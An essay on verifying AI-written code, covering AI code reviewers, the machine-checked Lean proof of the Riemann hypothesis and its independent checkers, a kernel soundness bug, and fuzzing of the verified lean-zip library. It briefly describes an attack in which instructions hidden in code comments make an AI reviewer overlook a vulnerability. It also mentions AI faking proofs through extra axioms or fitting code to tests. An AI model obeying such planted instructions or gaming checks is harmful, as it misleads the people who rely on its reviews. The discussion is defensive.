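Monperrus replies that companies already let automatic tests and security scanners block a release without a named person responsible for each result, and that the same rules could govern AI reviewers. The comparison is imperfect because a failed test stops a change, whereas an AI reviewer's approval lets one through, and someone still has to answer for any damage a wrong approval causes.

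Accountability is a good reason to have a named person approve each change, but not necessarily to have that person read it. Sumner took responsibility for the Bun port without reading most of it. Monperrus also keeps human approval for high-risk code and new architecture, so the two sides are closer than their titles suggest. They disagree mainly about whether a person has to look at an ordinary bug fix.

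For that question, shared blind spots matter more than accountability. Monperrus acknowledges that a model may overlook the same kind of vulnerability it tends to write, and proposes using specialised security models and groups of different reviewers that must all agree before a change is merged. The evidence on correlated mistakes suggests that these measures will help only partly. A person reading a random sample of approved code could find faults that all the reviewers miss, without delaying every merge. Such sampling would also have helped at Bun.

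An attacker could also tell an AI reviewer to overlook a vulnerability by hiding the instruction in a comment or a variable name. This attack does not work on people. Monperrus concedes that there is no complete defence against it. The danger was small at Bun, where the team's own agents wrote the code, but it is a strong reason for open-source projects to have a person look at changes from strangers.

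A team could settle much of the dispute for its own code by planting faults in it, as Monperrus suggests for measuring recall. Suppose the team plants 100 faults and the AI reviewers miss 33. It then gives human reviewers the files containing those 33, mixed with clean files so that they don't know where to look. If the human reviewers find 15, human reading is worth doing, at least in the riskier parts of the program. If they find one or two in a week, the team would do better to spend that week on tests.

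## Seventeen million lines of proof: acceptance by a small checker

People and AI reviewers both leave an unknown number of faults in the code they approve. Mathematicians can avoid leaving such faults in a proof by writing it in a language that lets a computer check every step. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, and it is written in Lean, a language for both programs and proofs.

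The proof has 17 million lines, about 17 times as many as Bun's diff. At 400 lines an hour, one person would need 42,500 hours, or 21 working years, to read it. In the announcement, Alpöge calls the argument "incredibly long" and expects that it would be huge and unreadable if written out in full. The people who maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof the next day, although nobody had read it through. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, gives their reasons.

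### Why nobody had to read it

Every Lean proof has to pass the kernel, a small program that accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, puts the size of such a kernel at a few thousand lines. Here is a toy example of its work, with two of the proofs left out:

```lean
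theorem even_of_four (n : ℕ) (h : 4 ∣ n) : 2 ∣ n := ...
theorem four_twelve : 4 ∣ 12 := ...
theorem two_twelve : 2 ∣ 12 := even_of_four 12 four_twelve
```

The text before `:=` states a theorem, and the text after it is the proof. The first theorem says that 2 divides every number that 4 divides, and the second that 4 divides 12. The kernel checks the third like this:

1. It puts 12 in place of `n` in the first theorem, which gives "if 4 divides 12, then 2 divides 12".
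2. It compares the condition with the second theorem. They match, so the condition holds.
3. It compares the conclusion with the third theorem's own statement. They match too, so it accepts the proof.

If the proof had cited a theorem about 16 instead of 12, the second step would have failed. The kernel can check a step without any information about its purpose or who wrote the proof. A useless step just wastes space. A wrong step makes the kernel reject the theorem, whereas a wrong line in a program like Bun often compiles and runs.

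People therefore have to read only the statement, the definitions it uses and the list of axioms, which are the assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. According to pengowray, in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, two of the project's 175,187 files contain the whole claim. The statement itself comes from Mathlib and fits on one line, here in slightly simplified notation:

```lean
∀ z : ℂ, riemannZeta z = 0 → z ≠ 1 → (¬∃ k : ℕ, z = -2 * (k + 1)) → z.re = 1 / 2
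```

In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number z, then the real part of z is ½. The statement leaves out the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the point 1, where the function has no ordinary value. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this definition for Mathlib.

Even a one-line statement needs careful reading. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematics blog post, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers when n is at least 3. This fails because 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The kernel would reject any proof of this statement, but a similar mistake could make a statement true and much too easy to prove.

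The axioms matter because an AI could declare the Riemann hypothesis an axiom and "prove" it in one line. The kernel would accept the proof, but Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard ones.

### What the checks covered

| Possible fault | Check |
|---|---|
| The statement does not express the Riemann hypothesis | Experts had vetted Mathlib's version |
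| Some files do not compile | Dozens of people compiled the whole project |
| The code proves something else under the same name | Two tools compared its theorem with a separate file containing only the statement |
| The proof relies on an extra assumption | Lean listed the axioms |
| The kernel wrongly accepts a false proof | Several other checkers examined the same proof |

Compiling a Lean project can run code from the project, which could in principle interfere with a checker on the same machine. The communities therefore also ran the checkers on an export, a 62 GB data file that contains the proof but can't execute anything. Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust, accepted the export in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads. A newer checker, con-leche, took just over three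 minutes on 64 threads.

Five files exceeded the default step limit of another checker, lean4lean, but passed once Sutherland raised the limit. An older version of con-leche didn't support one kind of definition in the proof, so it declined the proof, which is an inconvenient but safe way to handle unsupported input.

The mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the main checks on servers at the University of Waterloo, as he reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All the files compiled, Lean's kernel accepted every one again, and nanoda found no errors in the 1.5 million declarations on which the theorems depend. Rubinstein published the scripts, so anyone with a large enough computer can run them.

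On 25 November, Luke Sernau and others at Anthropic posted a version that Claude had helped shorten to about 76,000 lines. It proves exactly the same statements, and six kernels accepted it in a five-hour run. At the usual rate for code, someone could read it in 190 hours.

The shorter version adds little certainty, but it may help people understand the proof. Rubinstein's guide, written with three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November and still depended on thirteen unproved hypotheses. Mathematicians can rely on the theorem in the meantime, because nobody has to modify its proof. Developers have to keep changing a program, so they lose more if nobody understands it.

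### When the checker is wrong

The kernel can itself have bugs. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had skipped a check on a complicated kind of definition, which made it possible to prove any statement, including a false one. Lean's developers posted a fix one hour after they received a minimal example.

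A week-old copy of nanoda had also accepted the disproof, because of an unrelated bug. The current version no longer had that bug and would have rejected the disproof. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part from the kernel. Independent checkers can share mistakes, as AI reviewers can. But checkers that follow exact rules raise few false alarms, so a team can treat a single rejection as a reason to stop.

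*Validating a Lean Proof*, a section of the Lean Language Reference, classes unreviewed AI proofs as possibly malicious and recommends the strictest checks for them. This may be more caution than current models require. In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But the stricter checks take only hours of computing time, and they remove the need to guess an agent's intentions.

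### What a program would need

A kernel can check a program only if someone has stated in Lean what the program should do. Bun has no such formal specification. The closest thing it has is its test suite, which consists of examples, while a theorem can cover every possible input.

The statement of the Riemann hypothesis is unusually easy to check because it is one line and relies on definitions that experts had already checked. Axiom, an AI company, announced a proof of a theorem that is harder to state, the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions. By mid-November, the blogger at Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the most complicated groups.

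A valid proof can also prove less than a reader assumes. In October, OpenAI released 290 theorems with Lean code, and in about 38 cases the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper says it settles an algebra question open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary.

A specification of Bun would also be long, because it would have to define JavaScript, package installation, network protocols and the behaviour of several operating systems. Even developers who work in Lean may use tests in place of a full specification. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) defines a correct version of the app, a small blogging site, as one that passes the official test suites, and proves only a few properties separately.

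### lean-zip

Data compression is easier to specify. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean, had Claude write a Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. Claude first wrote a readable implementation, which passed zlib's existing tests. It then stated and proved the main properties as theorems. A faster version, with a proof that it behaves like the readable one, was still in progress in February.

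The central theorem, with shorter names, is:

```lean
theorem round_trip (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8)
    (maxSize : Nat) (h : data.size ≤ maxSize) :
    decompress (compress data level) maxSize = .ok data
```

Decompressing the compressed data returns the original at every compression level, for any data up to a chosen maximum size. The first version of the proof covered only data under 1 GB, a limit Claude picked to make it work. By June, the caller could choose the limit, according to a Lean (2026) presentation.

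De Moura argues that nobody can game a proof the way an AI can fit code to a set of tests. That is right for the theorem as stated, but the theorem does not fully specify compression. Two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it without making anything smaller. The theorem also does not require the output to follow the zlib format or cover damaged files that `compress` never produced. lean-zip has other theorems about the format, but the ordinary tests are still useful evidence that it works with existing files.

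kirancodes, in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, describes an attack on lean-zip. Claude got the code without the theorems and documentation, so that it would not give up on a program it knew to be verified. It ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, a total of 105,823,818 runs, and found no memory faults in the verified code. Part of the credit probably belongs to the Lean language, which prevents most such faults even in code without proofs.

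The fuzzers did find two faults elsewhere, and a ZIP file of 156 bytes could trigger either. A ZIP file records the size of its compressed data. lean-zip's archive reader, which no theorem covered, passed this number on without comparing it with the real size of the file. If the recorded size was several exabytes, the program requested more memory than the computer had and crashed.

The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime requests n + 24 bytes of memory. The largest number that fits into 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and a file that claims this size makes the sum overflow:

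(2⁶⁴ − 1) + 24 = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which the computer stores as 23

The runtime then reserved about 23 bytes and read the file into them, writing past the end. Any Lean program that passes on a size from an untrusted file could have this problem. lean-zip's theorems couldn't rule it out, because a Lean proof about a program assumes that the runtime works correctly.

A size check in the archive reader would have protected lean-zip from both faults. This protection could also have been specified, for example by requiring that the reader never request more memory than the file's size justifies. kirancodes compares the result to earlier tests of CompCert, a verified C compiler. Those tests found bugs in the compiler's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisations.

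### Newer programs with proofs

*Lean for AI, AI for Lean* (de Moura, March 2026) describes a small programming language that ten AI agents built in a weekend. De Moura did not edit the code, which has about 7,400 lines of Lean and 52 theorems, including proofs that five optimisations are correct.

con-leche, one of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof, is more ambitious. Claude wrote it and proved it consistent under Breitner's close supervision. The theorem says, roughly, that everything con-leche accepts is true in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that it executes about 30% fewer instructions than the official kernel when checking all of Mathlib, so the proof did not make it slow.

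The guarantee still has gaps. The official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and the proof assumes that set theory has no contradictions. A fault in Lean's compiler or runtime, like the one the lean-zip fuzzers found, could also make a correct program fail.

To guard against compiler and runtime faults, Breitner used AI to port con-leche to Rust and then proved that the port, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. This is much stronger than running two versions on the same inputs, as Kling did at Ladybird, because his proof also covers inputs that nobody tried. A compiler bug could make both checkers accept an invalid proof only if Lean and Rust happened to have matching faults.

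### A proof for Bun

The same approach is conceivable for Bun. De Moura recommends using a simple, slow program as the specification for a fast one, and in a port, the original program can serve as that specification. Trying to prove that the Rust and Zig versions behave alike would have exposed the crash on text with an odd number of bytes. Nobody would have had to think of odd lengths in advance, because the proof would have had to cover them.

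But such a proof would require an exact mathematical description of Zig, Rust and every C and C++ library that Bun calls, including its JavaScript engine. It would also require the port to reproduce the old version's bugs. It would cover speed only if the specification did, so a proof that the SQLite rebuild returns the right rows would not have ruled out a lookup that reads the whole table.

Proving selected parts is more realistic. For the text conversion, a specification could require that the function always return a result and ignore a leftover byte at the end. The specification would take a few lines, and an AI could probably write the proof. A developer would still have to choose which functions to specify, and that choice can easily leave out the code that handles untrusted files, as the lean-zip faults show.

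De Moura says that writing a specification is easier than writing an optimised implementation. This is plausible for zlib, which has a clear public standard. But much of Bun is meant to behave like Node.js, including in ways that no standard describes, so its developers would first have to find out and agree on what is correct, and repeat some of this work whenever they changed a feature.
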